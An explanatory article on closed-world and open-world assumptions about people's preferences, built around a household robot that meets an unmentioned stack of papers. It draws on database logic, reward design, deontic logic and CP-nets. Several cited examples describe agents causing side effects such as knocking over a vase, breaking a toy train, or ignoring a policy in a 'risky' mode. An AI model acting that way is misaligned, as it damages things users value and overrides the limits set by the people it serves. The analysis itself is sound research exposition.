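# Closed-world and open-world assumptions about human preferences

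## What are closed-world and open-world assumptions about preferences?

Closed-world and open-world assumptions about preferences are two rules for dealing with what a person has not said. Anyone who acts on another person's behalf has an incomplete record of what that person wants, such as a few instructions, past choices and complaints. If a preference is missing from the record, an agent making a closed-world assumption concludes that the person does not have it, while an agent making an open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

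Suppose a user tells a household robot to clean the kitchen floor and leave the vase alone. A stack of papers lies on the floor in the robot's way, and nobody has mentioned it. The robot might assume that the user doesn't care what happens to the papers, that the user may care, or that the user objects to the robot moving them.

If the robot makes the closed-world assumption, it looks for a preference about the papers, finds none and concludes that the user does not care what happens to them. A robot that makes the open-world assumption concludes instead that the user may care. The papers could be tax documents that took an afternoon to sort, old newspapers that the user would be glad to see gone, or something the user has never thought about. The robot's record rules out none of these. A preference that a person may or may not have, and has not expressed to the agent, is an unstated preference.

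Neither assumption leads the robot to believe that the user objects. That belief comes from a separate, stricter rule, under which the robot treats every change that nobody has approved as unwanted. This default prohibition is easy to confuse with the open-world assumption because a robot following either one may steer around the stack of papers. But a robot that does not know whether the papers matter has a reason to ask, while a robot that presumes an objection treats the answer as known. The prohibition also settles what the robot should do, whereas a robot that considers a preference unknown needs a further rule to choose an action.

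A user who has looked at the papers and says that either place is fine has compared two outcomes and told the robot that they are indifferent between them. Under a closed-world assumption, the robot also attributes indifference to a user who has said nothing.

### Timetables and medical histories

The names come from the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. His paper *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) considers how a system that answers questions from a database should respond when it finds no proof of a statement. His example is an airline database that contains every flight and the cities it connects. If he finds no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, he concludes that it does not. He is making the closed-world assumption, which is roughly that any statement the system cannot prove from its record is false. Under the open-world assumption, a statement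 the system cannot prove may still be true.

A closed-world assumption is useful because it lets a database list only the positive facts about a domain. Reiter pointed out that the negative facts generally far outnumber the positive ones. Without the assumption, an airline would have to list every connection it does not fly. Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, credits Reiter with observing that queries in SQL, the standard database language, treat unlisted facts as false. In an example from the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a user tells an agent which switches are up, and the agent concludes that all the others are down. This works because a switch goes unmentioned only when it is down, not when its position is unknown.

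People use the same shortcut in conversation. In an example from the web standards body W3C, someone hears that Fred has two brothers, Bob and Jim, and later concludes that Fred has no sisters, because the speaker would have mentioned them. The kitchen robot could similarly reason that a user who thought of the vase would have thought of the papers. This inference is unreliable if the user gave the instruction from another room or if someone put the papers down later, because the user then had no occasion to mention them.

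A medical history is the standard example of the open-world assumption. A patient's file may contain no entry for a penicillin allergy because the patient has none, or because nobody asked, and a doctor who confuses the two can do serious harm. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, part of a standard for exchanging health records, therefore distinguishes a statement that a patient has no known allergies from a record that omits allergies and from a statement that nobody reviewed them. It also has a code for a list that is empty because nobody has asked yet. When a patient does report having no allergies, it generally recommends an explicit entry over an empty list, partly so that software can find all allergy data in one place. In the kitchen example, "I don't mind where the papers go" would correspond to the entry for no known allergy, but the robot's actual information corresponds to the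 code for not asked.

The choice between a closed-world and an open-world assumption depends on whether the record is complete, so health data do not always call for an open world, nor timetables for a closed one. In a 2007 discussion among people working on health data, one participant suggested that it is fair to assume a patient is not taking a drug that the record does not list. Rubin (2007), a physician at Stanford, replied that this is dangerous, because omissions from drug histories happen all the time. He was just as wary of general statements about which assumption suits health care, and wanted people to examine the specific case. Reiter states that leaving negative facts implicit presumes total knowledge of the domain, and that someone ignorant of even one fact of the relevant kind cannot use the convention for that kind of fact.

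By that standard, a person's preferences look much more like a medical history than a timetable. An airline can publish a complete timetable because it decides which flights exist. There is no comparable way to complete a list of what a user wants done, or left undone, with every object in a house.

### The missing reward term

Databases hold statements, while many AI agents work with scores, so the distinction needs a little translation. A feature is one describable aspect of the world, such as whether the papers have been moved. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions, and designers use it to represent what a person wants. In a common form the score is a weighted sum of features. For the kitchen, a designer who writes down only what the user said might get

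R(s) = 10 · clean(s) − 20 · vase(s),

where clean(s) is 1 if the floor is clean in state s and 0 otherwise, and vase(s) is 1 if the robot has disturbed the vase. The weights 10 and −20 are invented for illustration. A clean floor with the vase untouched scores 10 if the papers are where the user left them. It also scores 10 if they are in the bin. The difference that moving the papers makes to the score is exactly zero.

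So the designer has made a closed-world assumption about the papers without saying so, and quite possibly without noticing. Leaving the papers out of the reward function has the same effect as giving them zero weight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same mechanism in an office, where a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A designer who specifies one task and ignores the rest of a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" over things that it might be harmful to change. The designer could easily add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room contains many other things a robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise them all. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes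 the more general point that agents that optimise a reward function are indifferent to whatever its designer inadvertently left out.

Converting a record into a score also loses information. If the user had said "I don't mind about the papers", a careful designer would give the papers a weight of zero, which has the same effect as having no term for them. The score therefore cannot distinguish a user who said they don't mind from one who said nothing, a distinction the allergy record was built to preserve.

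To leave the matter open, the designer has to add a term, w · papers(s), without fixing w. Here papers(s) is 1 if the robot has moved the stack. Each belief the robot might have about the papers is then a belief about w. Under the closed-world assumption, w is zero. Under the open-world assumption, w may be negative, zero or positive, and the robot can't tell which from the record. Under a default prohibition, w is so negative that no gain in cleanliness makes up for moving the stack.

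Many agents also assign probabilities to the possible values of w. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees the evidence in question. A robot might start with a 60 percent chance that the user does not mind, 30 percent that the user objects and 10 percent that the user would like the papers gone. These figures are again invented. The open-world assumption does not supply a prior, so any choice of prior needs a separate argument. Amodei and colleagues sketch one for a prior on which random changes are more likely to be bad than good, since the environment already fits people's preferences fairly well. The right prior also depends on the object. Their cleaning robot should throw out things that are unlikely to belong to anyone, such as a stray candy wrapper, and put aside things that might, such as a stray phone. A stack of papers is more likely to belong to someone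 than the wrapper is, but less likely than the phone.

A robot can be unsure of every weight in its reward and still be closed-world about anything outside its set of features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies robots that learn a weighted-sum reward from a person whose teaching leaves some features underspecified. The robot doesn't know the person's true weights, but the method assumes access to a set of candidate features. If that set has no feature for the papers, the robot has no weight for them to be unsure about.

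### Why unknown is not forbidden

A side effect is a change the agent causes that was not part of the task, such as moving the papers. One way to protect the papers is to penalise all side effects. This is the closest counterpart in the technical literature to the default prohibition, though a penalty is milder than a ban because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

Shah and colleagues show how such a rule departs from an open-minded view of the user. They built small simulated rooms in which a robot serves a user named Alice, whose stated reward leaves out part of what she wants. One policy penalised any change in the room's features from their initial values. It kept the robot from breaking a vase. But in a room with a toy train running on a track, the robot broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. In another room, the train needed a new battery to keep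 running. Alice wanted it running, but in the harder version of the test the stated reward covered only reaching a purple door. The policy counted fitting the battery as a side effect and failed the test. A second policy, which penalised the robot for making states of the room harder to reach than if it had done nothing, also failed.

Shah and colleagues' method had the robot look for evidence of what Alice wanted. Because one battery was already gone and the train was still running, the robot inferred that she wanted it to run and delivered another battery. These are hand-built environments with hand-coded features, so they don't show how often a household robot would meet such a case. But they are enough to show that treating every unapproved change as unwanted is an assumption about the user, and that it is false whenever the user would welcome the change.

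### Preferences, permissions and instructions

So far, "preference" has meant anything the user might have in mind about the papers, but some purposes require finer distinctions. A preference ranks outcomes. For example, the user would rather have the papers on the floor than on the table. A permission allows the agent to take an action, whether or not anyone wants it done. An instruction tells the agent to do something or to refrain. The user may prefer that the papers stay where they are but still permit the robot to move them, or may want them gone but not want a robot to handle them. "Leave the vase alone" is an instruction, and it is good evidence that the user wants the vase to stay where it is, but it is not proof, because the user may be planning to move it themselves.

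The result of a closed-world assumption depends on what the record lists. If it lists the user's objections and none concerns the papers, the robot concludes that the user does not object to moving them. If it lists the user's permissions and none concerns the papers, the same reasoning leads the robot to conclude that it has no permission to move them. This may explain some of the confusion about default prohibition, which resembles caution about an unknown preference but can come from a closed-world assumption about permissions. Even then, the lack of a permission does not show that the user objects.

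Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, often centres on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, and criticises the thesis that an AI system aligned to one person should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. On that thesis, permissions and instructions would matter to the agent chiefly as evidence of preferences. The thesis can therefore miss cases where a user wants the papers gone but has not authorised the robot to touch them.

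### The same problem under other names

Alignment researchers mostly discuss these questions without Reiter's vocabulary, writing instead about side effects, reward uncertainty (giving an agent a range of possible reward functions instead of one) and underspecified rewards or instructions. Calling a missing reward term a closed-world assumption is therefore an interpretation. The closest link in the older literature is the frame problem, which is that a description of an action must specify what stays the same as well as what changes. Shah and colleagues draw this analogy, arguing that a reward is likely to specify what to do and omit what not to do. Amodei and colleagues mention the same connection more tentatively, as an intuition.

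*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) is a recent exception that uses the term explicitly. Its tests of language models follow the open-world assumption. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, it is determined that they prefer a to c. If the stated preferences neither entail nor refute a comparison, it is undetermined, and the only answer scored as correct is that one cannot tell. The tests use ranked lists of the kind economists use to allocate houses or match partners, and involve no robots or rewards, but the same test can be applied to the kitchen example. The user's two instructions rank a clean floor above a dirty one and an undisturbed vase above a disturbed one. They do not determine a preference between two clean floors that differ only in where the papers lie.

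## How do the two assumptions differ in logic?

Suppose the kitchen robot keeps a record of what the user objects to it moving. The record has four entries, which a programmer might write like this:

- objects(vase)
- on(vase, mat)
- if on(x, y) and objects(x), then objects(y)
- ¬objects(chair)

The user objects to the robot moving the vase, which stands on a mat. If the user objects to the robot moving something, they also object to it moving whatever that thing stands on. The sign ¬ means "not", so the last entry means that the user doesn't mind the robot moving the chair. No entry mentions the papers.

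Reiter defined the closed-world assumption in terms of positive ground statements. A ground statement is about particular named things, as objects(papers) is, and a positive one contains no "not". The robot takes every such statement it can form and tries to prove it from the record. If no proof exists, it adds the statement's negation. Let D be the record, P any predicate (a property or relation, such as "objects") and c any named thing or things. The robot then reasons from

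D ∪ {¬P(c) : D does not prove P(c)}.

Under the open-world assumption, a system reasons from D alone. It answers yes if a statement follows from D, no if its negation does, and unknown if neither does.

| Does the user object to the robot moving... | Open-world answer | Closed-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| the vase? | yes | yes |
| the mat? | yes | yes |
| the chair? | no | no |
| the papers? | unknown | no |

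The robot answers yes about the mat, even though no entry lists that objection, because it can derive the objection from what it knows about the vase. So the closed-world assumption denies only what the robot cannot prove, not everything that is unlisted.

Reiter proved that both assumptions give the same answer to a simple request for the things that have some property, provided that closing the record does not produce a contradiction. If someone asks what the user objects to, the robot lists the vase and the mat under either assumption. The answers differ when someone asks what the user does not object to. Reiter illustrates this with a table of which of four teachers, a to d, teaches which student. Teachers c and d have no entry for student B. When asked who does not teach B, a system with the closed-world assumption names c and d, while a system with the open-world assumption names nobody,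 which Reiter calls counterintuitive. His intuition relies on the table being complete. If the robot only has a list of objections that the user mentioned in passing, it seems better for it not to name the papers as something the user does not object to.

Under the closed-world assumption, the entry recording that the user doesn't mind about the chair adds nothing, because the robot would have assumed this anyway. Reiter proved that, for a large class of records that includes this one, deleting all the purely negative entries leaves every closed-world answer unchanged.

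### Withdrawing a conclusion

If the user now adds "and don't move the papers", objects(papers) follows from the record, and the closed-world robot has to drop the negation it had added. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call closed-world reasoning non-monotonic because it lacks the property. A robot with the open-world assumption moves from "unknown" to "yes" without withdrawing any conclusion.

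A program can easily withdraw a conclusion, but the robot may already have acted on it. If the robot put the papers out with the recycling at ten o'clock and someone objects at eleven, the program can correct its record, but that won't bring back the papers.

*Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots* (Pineda, Hernández and colleagues, 2020) describes Golem-III, a robot demonstrated as a home assistant. When events do not match its expectations, the robot works out what to do from a knowledge base that includes the user's preferences. Pineda and colleagues hold that representing such knowledge requires a non-monotonic system, meaning one that can withdraw conclusions when it learns more. Non-monotonic reasoning is broader than the closed-world assumption, however. A robot that presumes the user wants tea until it hears otherwise is also reasoning non-monotonically, but it assumes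 a preference where the closed-world assumption would have it assume there is none.

Logic programs usually implement the closed-world assumption through negation as failure. Reiter noted the connection with the programming language PROLOG, in which "not" means "not provable". To check whether the user does not object to the robot moving the papers, a PROLOG program tries to prove that the user does object. It looks for the entry objects(papers) and finds none. It then tries the rule about things that stand on other things, but the rule doesn't apply because the program finds nothing standing on the papers. Since there are no other possible proofs, it reports that the user does not object.

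The result is only a fact about the program's search, not about the user. *Negation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Halle, suggests interpreting this "not" with an operator that means "I know that". On this reading, "not objects(papers)" means that the program does not know of an objection. That is true, and a robot with the open-world assumption could accept it too. The robot uses the closed-world assumption when it infers "there is no objection" from "I know of no objection".

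Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, made it possible to write that step down. They saw it as an important limitation of traditional logic programming that it could not deal directly with incomplete information, and they added classical negation alongside negation as failure. A programmer can then write ¬objects(x) for "the user does not object" and not objects(x) for "the program finds no objection". A single rule connects them:

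¬objects(x) if not objects(x).

The answer about the papers is no if the program includes this rule and unknown otherwise. Reiter's original definition covers every predicate in the record, but a programmer can include a rule like this for some predicates and not others.

### An objection to one of two things

Suppose that the robot moved both the papers and a laptop yesterday, and the user complained that it had moved something it shouldn't have. The robot can record the complaint as

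objects(papers) or objects(laptop).

The complaint proves neither objects(papers) nor objects(laptop), because either item may have been the problem. Following Reiter's definition, the robot therefore adds both negations. Together they mean that the user objects to neither, which contradicts the complaint. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could prove both that the user objects to it moving the chair and that they don't. Reiter illustrated the problem with a record whose only entry is "Pa or Pb".

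The open-world assumption avoids this contradiction. The robot answers yes if asked whether the user objects to it moving at least one of the two things, and unknown if asked about either one separately. Reiter calls such a result an indefinite answer, meaning that one of the alternatives holds but the record doesn't show which. He proved that the closed-world assumption never leaves an answer indefinite, because the robot treats its knowledge as complete. Here its knowledge is incomplete, and treating it as complete produces the contradiction.

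Reiter also identified a large class of records that stay consistent under the closed-world assumption. These records are consistent to begin with and contain only Horn clauses. A Horn clause is an entry that has at most one positive statement when written as alternatives connected by "or". Plain facts are Horn clauses, and so are rules with several conditions and one conclusion, because "if A and B, then C" amounts to "not A, or not B, or C". The kitchen record met this condition until the complaint added an entry with two positive statements. Some records outside the class also stay consistent. For example, if the user later explains that the papers were the problem, the robot can assume without contradiction that the user had no objection about the laptop, even though the complaint is still on record.

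An entry such as "this flight goes to Paris or to Rome" is of little use in a timetable. But evidence about preferences often takes this either-or form, because people tend to complain after several things have changed and don't always say which change bothered them.

One way to fix the problem is the generalized closed-world assumption. It uses models, which are situations that fit the record. Leaving aside the vase and the mat, the user might object to the robot moving only the papers, only the laptop, or both, perhaps along with other things such as a rug. A model is minimal if no objections can be removed from it without contradicting the record. "Only the papers" and "only the laptop" are minimal, but "both" is not, because either objection can be removed. Under the generalized assumption, the robot rules out an objection only if no minimal model includes it. It still concludes that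 the user does not object to it moving the rug, but it leaves the papers and the laptop unknown.

Circumscription, a method due to the computer scientist John McCarthy, uses the same minimal models but draws more conclusions from them. The robot accepts every statement that is true in all of them. *Circumscription Implies Predicate Completion (Sometimes)* (Reiter, 1982) gives the formula, which tests candidate lists. For the predicate "objects", if a list satisfies every entry in the record and the user objects to everything on it, then the list includes everything the user objects to.

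Applied to the complaint alone, the formula implies that the user objects to the robot moving exactly one of the two items, the papers or the laptop. The complaint means that the user objects to at least one of these. A list containing only the papers satisfies the complaint, so if the user objects to the robot moving the papers, they object to nothing else. The same reasoning applies to the laptop.

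But the complaint doesn't support "exactly one". A user who came home to find the papers and the laptop in a heap might well object to both. The generalized assumption allows for that. Circumscription rules it out, so although it avoids the contradiction, it still attributes to the user something they never said.

Reiter's 1982 paper connects circumscription with a simpler idea, Clark's predicate completion, which treats the known sufficient conditions for a predicate as necessary too. In his example, block A is on a table and block B is on A. These facts alone don't prove that nothing is on B, but they do if we assume they list every case of one thing being on another. Reiter proved that circumscription implies completion whenever each clause contains at most one positive statement using the predicate in question. Both methods require someone to name a predicate to close.

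### Choosing the predicate

So far the robot has kept a list of objections, but it could keep a list of permissions instead. When moving the papers is on neither list, a robot that assumes its list of objections is complete concludes that there is no objection and is free to move them, whereas one that assumes its list of permissions is complete concludes that it may not. The rule of inference is the same in both cases, and only the predicate ("objects" or "permits") differs.

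Computer security has a similar pair of policies, both of which treat a list as complete. A default-allow email filter delivers every message except those from blocked senders. A default-deny firewall rejects every connection except those on an approved list.

A designer might want the protection of both lists and close "objects" and "permits" together. On its own this is consistent. The robot concludes that the user neither objects to it moving the papers nor permits it, which may well be true of someone who hasn't thought about them. It then needs a further rule for acting without either. The trouble starts if the designer also wants the record to settle every case and adds the rule

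objects(x) or permits(x)

for everything in the kitchen. This is the complaint about the papers and the laptop over again, with two predicates in place of two objects. The robot cannot prove that the user objects to it moving the papers or that the user permits it, so it denies both and contradicts the rule. Now the contradiction arises for every object that nobody has mentioned. Anyone who wants the record to give a verdict on everything has to decide which of the two lists to close.

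A hospital scheduling program shows what can happen when a list of known objections is treated as complete. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) presents an agent that assigns nurses to shifts under twenty policies, eighteen of which describe individual nurses' preferences. The agent receives three penalty points for each preference it violates. One nurse, Zelda, prefers the day shift and wants her first weekly day off to be a Saturday, and her schedule for the month gives her both. The program has no policy about the preferences of another nurse, Howard. It gives him a mixture of early-morning, evening and night shifts, including a Friday night shift followed by an early-morning shift on Saturday.

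Merhout and Inclezan include the two schedules to show what their program produces, and they do not describe Howard's as a closed-world inference. But the program has no penalty for violating a preference it does not contain, so the agent schedules Howard as if he had none. He may have strong views about working a Saturday morning after a Friday night. Applying the closed-world assumption to a list of approved shifts instead would not have helped the hospital much, because if nurses could work only the shifts they had explicitly accepted, the agent could not give Howard any.

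Closing the list of permissions can also make the record conflict with the user's own instructions. The user has told the robot to clean the kitchen floor. If that includes the floor under the papers, the robot has to move them, but with "permits" closed it concludes that it may not. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) points out that policies written in AOPL, a language for specifying what an agent may and must do, can make an action both obligatory and not permitted, which it treats as undesirable because it looks contradictory. A designer could avoid the conflict by taking an instruction to imply permission for whatever it requires, but then "clean the floor" might allow the robot to move the papers.

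### Weak and strong permission

Philosophers discussed the same choice in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, before Reiter wrote about databases. Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, distinguishes two kinds of permission. An act has weak permission if no norm forbids it. It has strong permission if, roughly, an authority has considered the act and decided to permit it. By this test, the user gave the robot strong permission to move the chair. The robot has only weak permission to move the papers, as it does for any act the user has never thought about.

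In earlier work von Wright had equated permission with the absence of a prohibition, but he gave up that view partly because nobody can list all possible acts. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. For example, nobody could get drunk before someone discovered how to distil alcohol. In his view there will always be many acts whose status an authority has never considered, and its silence about them is not a decision. A household robot also makes new acts possible. A user who has never owned one has had no reason to form a view on whether a machine should lift a stack of papers, carry it to another room and put it back in a slightly different order.

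Von Wright also called whole systems of norms "closed" or "open". In a closed system, every act falls under some norm. An authority can close a system by permitting everything it has not forbidden. The opposite principle, that everything not permitted is forbidden, leads to a contradiction. Suppose the user has permitted neither moving the papers nor leaving them. The principle forbids both, but the robot must do one or the other. Permitting both causes no such problem.

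An authority can make the prohibition consistent by limiting it to actions. If the user has not permitted the robot to move the papers, the robot must not move them, so it may leave them alone. Default-deny rules for robots tacitly rely on this limit. But von Wright observed that an authority could just as consistently forbid every omission it had not permitted. Logic alone therefore does not make inaction the safe default, and inaction is not always what people want. In Shah and colleagues' test, for example, the toy train needed a new battery.

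The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin drew a related distinction between norms and norm-propositions. As Åqvist (2008) explains, a norm prescribes that something ought to be, may be or must not be done, while a norm-proposition describes what some authority has prescribed. When the user says "You may move the papers", that is a norm. "The user has not forbidden the robot to move the papers" is a norm-proposition, and it can be true even when the user has issued no norm about the papers. Von Wright accordingly denied that weak permissions, meaning the mere absence of a prohibition, are norms. A weak permission has the same standing as an answer obtained through negation as failure, since both rest on a search of the record that found nothing.

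Some philosophers doubt that strong permission adds anything. In *Sin permiso*, Monti (2013) reconstructs Alf Ross's arguments against the idea of a permissive norm and Alchourrón and Bulygin's replies. If someone may do whatever no norm forbids, it is hard to see what an explicit permission changes.

On one account, an explicit permission can survive a later prohibition. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) builds on the idea that a strong permission is an explicit exception. It defines something as obligatory if it follows from the rules that impose obligations and no strong permission goes against it. Suppose the user has permitted the robot to move the chair and now says, "Don't move anything in the kitchen." By this definition the robot may still move the chair but not the papers, because only the chair is covered by a strong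 permission. Strong permission therefore has a practical effect, but it may not be the one the user wanted, since they may have meant the new instruction to cancel the old permission. Settling that would require priorities among norms, which the paper leaves aside.

Bulygin thought that lawyers need a sharp distinction between weak and strong permission to make sense of gaps in the law, and that judges have discretion when a case falls in a gap. *Varieties of permission and judicial discretion* examines his dispute on these points with Juan Ruiz Manero, who proposed distinguishing protected from unprotected permissions instead. An open record puts the robot in something like the position of Bulygin's judge, because the case has to be decided on some basis other than the record.

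In the policy language AOPL, a human controller can change a setting that determines how the agent treats actions the policy doesn't settle. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) uses AOPL's definitions of compliance. An action is strongly compliant if the policy proves that the agent may do it, and weakly compliant if the policy does not prove that the agent may not do it. It is underspecified if the policy proves neither that the agent may do it nor that it may not. A default-deny rule would allow only strongly compliant actions, while a default-allow rule would allow all weakly compliant actions, including underspecified ones.

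Glaze and Inclezan's agents follow neither rule exactly. In "safe" mode the agent favours explicitly permitted actions, in "normal" mode it favours a shorter plan over explicit permission, and in "risky" mode it ignores the policy. Glaze and Inclezan tested the modes on a simulated mining robot that had to collect gold, silver and iron from a grid of nine locations. The safe plan took 14 actions, the normal plan 12 and the risky plan 7. These numbers do not measure how much longer a plan gets when the agent is careful about underspecified actions, because in safe and normal modes the robot also had to avoid some of the more dangerous locations, and in risky mode it ignored the required order of collection.

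The order of priorities is more informative than the length of the plans. In both the safe and the normal mode, the agent first tries to complete as many parts of its task as it can. If the kitchen robot worked this way and the floor under the papers counted as part of the task, it would move the papers even in safe mode, unless a norm forbade it. Its record would be open because it would treat the user's permission as unknown, but it would still act. A robot with a closed list of permissions would leave the papers alone, because it would conclude that the user had not permitted it to touch them. Whether a robot's record is open or closed therefore does not by itself determine how cautious the robot is.

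## How do they complete an incomplete preference ordering?

So far the robot's record has held statements about one thing at a time, such as "the user objects to the robot moving the papers". A preference compares two outcomes, so a record of preferences can also lack a comparison. Suppose the user says of the stack of papers, "I'd rather you filed those than put them in the bin." The robot could also scan the papers and shred the originals. The user hasn't said how this compares with filing or binning, so the robot has to decide what, if anything, to assume.

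### Why a comparison may be missing

Three different users could have given this instruction. The first has compared filing with scanning and is indifferent, meaning equally happy with both. The second has compared them and finds them incomparable. Scanning would make the papers searchable but would destroy some original signatures, and this user considers neither option better, nor the two equally good. The third has a clear ranking, or would form one if asked, but the robot is ignorant of it.

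If the robot records only which outcomes the user prefers to which, it cannot tell these users apart. Write a ≻ b for "the user prefers a to b". A strict partial order is a set of such pairs in which no outcome is preferred to itself, and a ≻ c whenever a ≻ b and b ≻ c. For all three users, the robot's set contains only the pair filing ≻ binning. Even if the first two users explained their positions, the robot could not record their explanations in this set.

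A designer can improve on this by recording "at least as good as" instead of "better than". Indifference then appears as two entries, one in each direction. But incomparability and ignorance still look the same, because in both cases there is no entry in either direction.

The difference affects what the robot should do next. Asking the third user would settle the matter, but asking the first is unnecessary, and the second has already thought about it and has no ranking to report. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, call this the difference between absence of knowledge and knowledge of absence, and show that it also changes what an agent can infer. Suppose the robot learns that the user ranks nothing above filing. If the user has a complete ranking without ties, the user must prefer filing to both binning and scanning. If the ranking may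 have gaps, the robot can conclude only that the user prefers neither of them to filing.

Some evidence suggests that the gaps are often in people's preferences and not just in the records of them. Cailloux and Destercke cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean the beach completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000. When the researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48 percent picked the complete clean-up. They asked another 170 people to fill in a missing figure so that the programmes would be equally attractive, and the answers implied that only 12 percent preferred the complete clean-up. The two groups contained different people, so the experiment did not show anyone changing their mind, but the two methods should give similar results if most people have a settled ranking. Cailloux and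 Destercke count a preference as real only if it survives irrelevant changes in how someone asks about it, and by that standard many people's preferences are incomplete. They also mention a proposal to detect incomparability by seeing whether someone will pay a small price to postpone the decision.

### All else being equal

The user's remark about the papers leaves out the rest of the kitchen. Presumably the user would not want the papers filed at the cost of a smashed vase. A natural reading is that the user prefers filing to binning ceteris paribus, meaning all else being equal. For any fixed arrangement y of everything else,

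(filed, y) ≻ (binned, y).

So an outcome with filed papers is preferred to one with binned papers if the floor is clean in both or dirty in both.

*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1999) organises such statements into conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. For each feature, the user names the other features that affect their preference about it, called its parents, and then ranks the feature's values for each combination of the parents' values. This takes far less work than ranking whole outcomes, since twenty yes-or-no features produce over a million of them.

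Suppose the user wants the papers back on the floor if it is clean, and on the table if it is dirty. "Floor clean" is then a parent of "where the papers are", and the network contains three statements:

- clean ≻ dirty
- if the floor is clean, papers on the floor ≻ papers on the table
- if the floor is dirty, papers on the table ≻ papers on the floor

The robot can now compare outcomes by changing one feature at a time. The second statement ranks a clean floor with the papers back on it above a clean floor with the papers on the table. The first ranks the latter above a dirty floor with the papers on the table, because the papers are in the same place in both. The third ranks a dirty floor with the papers on it below that, in last place. Together, the statements rank all four outcomes and imply that a dirty floor is worse than misplaced papers, although the user never compared the two. Boutilier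 and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising. It follows from the structure of the network, in which violating a parent's preference is worse than violating a child's.

The ranking is less complete when neither feature depends on the other. If the user prefers a clean floor to a dirty one and filed papers to binned ones, a clean floor with filed papers is best and a dirty floor with binned papers is worst. The robot cannot rank a clean floor with binned papers against a dirty floor with filed papers, because all-else-equal statements don't cover trade-offs between independent features. A weighted-sum reward always ranks them, but only because the designer has chosen the weights.

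CP-nets also need a rule for features that the user has not mentioned. Boutilier and colleagues assume that the user fills in every table, but a later extension lets a table be empty. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) use an empty table to describe a town whose rules allow residents to keep a cat or not, but don't cover bobcats. They represent the town's attitude to cats as indifference and to bobcats as incomparability. Because the bobcat table is empty, no chain of comparisons connects outcomes with a bobcat to outcomes without one, and the ranking splits in two. Similarly, if the kitchen robot has an empty table for whether the papers have moved, it can't even rank a clean floor with the papers moved above a filthy floor with the papers in place.

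Calegari and colleagues call two outcomes strongly incomparable if they lie in separate parts of the ranking like this, and weakly incomparable if they lie in the same part but neither ranks above the other. The clean floor with binned papers and the dirty floor with filed papers are weakly incomparable, since both rank below a clean floor with filed papers. Calegari and colleagues consider weak incomparability easier to repair, because the person already has preferences about each feature and only needs to say how the features interact.

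By this test, scanning is strongly incomparable with both filing and binning. But the test classifies gaps in the record without identifying their cause. A user who has never thought of scanning and a user who has agonised over it would both leave scanning unconnected to the other outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the person's true ranking is complete, so every gap reflects ignorance. The experiment with the beach programmes gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

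### Where to put the outcome nobody mentioned

If the user does have a complete ranking, possibly with ties, then five rankings fit the statement that filing is better than binning.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|
| scanning, then filing, then binning | none |
| scanning and filing level, then binning | minimal specificity |
| filing, then scanning, then binning | none |
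| filing, then scanning and binning level | maximal specificity |
| filing, then binning, then scanning | none |

Under the minimal-specificity rule, the robot starts with every outcome in the top rank and moves one down only if a statement requires it. Binning has to go below filing, but nothing requires scanning to move, so scanning stays in the top rank with filing. Under the maximal-specificity rule, the robot starts with every outcome in the bottom rank and moves one up only if a statement requires it. Filing moves up, and scanning stays in the bottom rank with binning. The rules get their names because a ranking is considered more specific the more outcomes it excludes from the higher ranks.

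Both rules are closed-world in spirit, because each turns a missing comparison into a definite one. Both also treat the user as indifferent between options when the user never said so. Under the open-world assumption, the robot keeps all five rankings and accepts only what they have in common, that filing beats binning.

Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, argues for treating every outcome as being as good as the stated preferences allow. He considers a factory robot whose user wants blemished parts painted. To paint a part, the robot must move a piece of equipment to one of three places, and the user has not said where it should go. Logic alone does not rule out a hidden preference against any of the three, so the robot cannot show that any move is acceptable and cannot decide what to do. Boutilier borrows System Z, a method for reasoning with default rules,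 to rank the outcomes. The three places then rank equally, so the robot can use any of them.

Boutilier assumes that the preferences users state are the only ones they hold, because users are indifferent to many things and listing them all would be a burden. He also argues that if a rule excluded some outcomes with a painted part from the top rank, a robot told only to paint the part would have to pursue something more. Tan and Pearl had argued that unmentioned outcomes should tend towards indifference, not towards the top. Boutilier replied that his framework has no neutral point because it only ranks outcomes relative to one another.

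This reasoning is persuasive for the equipment, where the three places are different ways of doing what the user asked, but much less persuasive for scanning. The user has ranked only two outcomes, so a robot following the rule would also put burning the papers, or giving them to a neighbour, level with filing. The result also depends on how the designer records the user's words. Boutilier's logic can express either "ideally, the papers are filed" or a comparison between filing and binning. If the designer uses the "ideally" statement, every outcome without filed papers falls below the top, and the same rule puts scanning level with binning.

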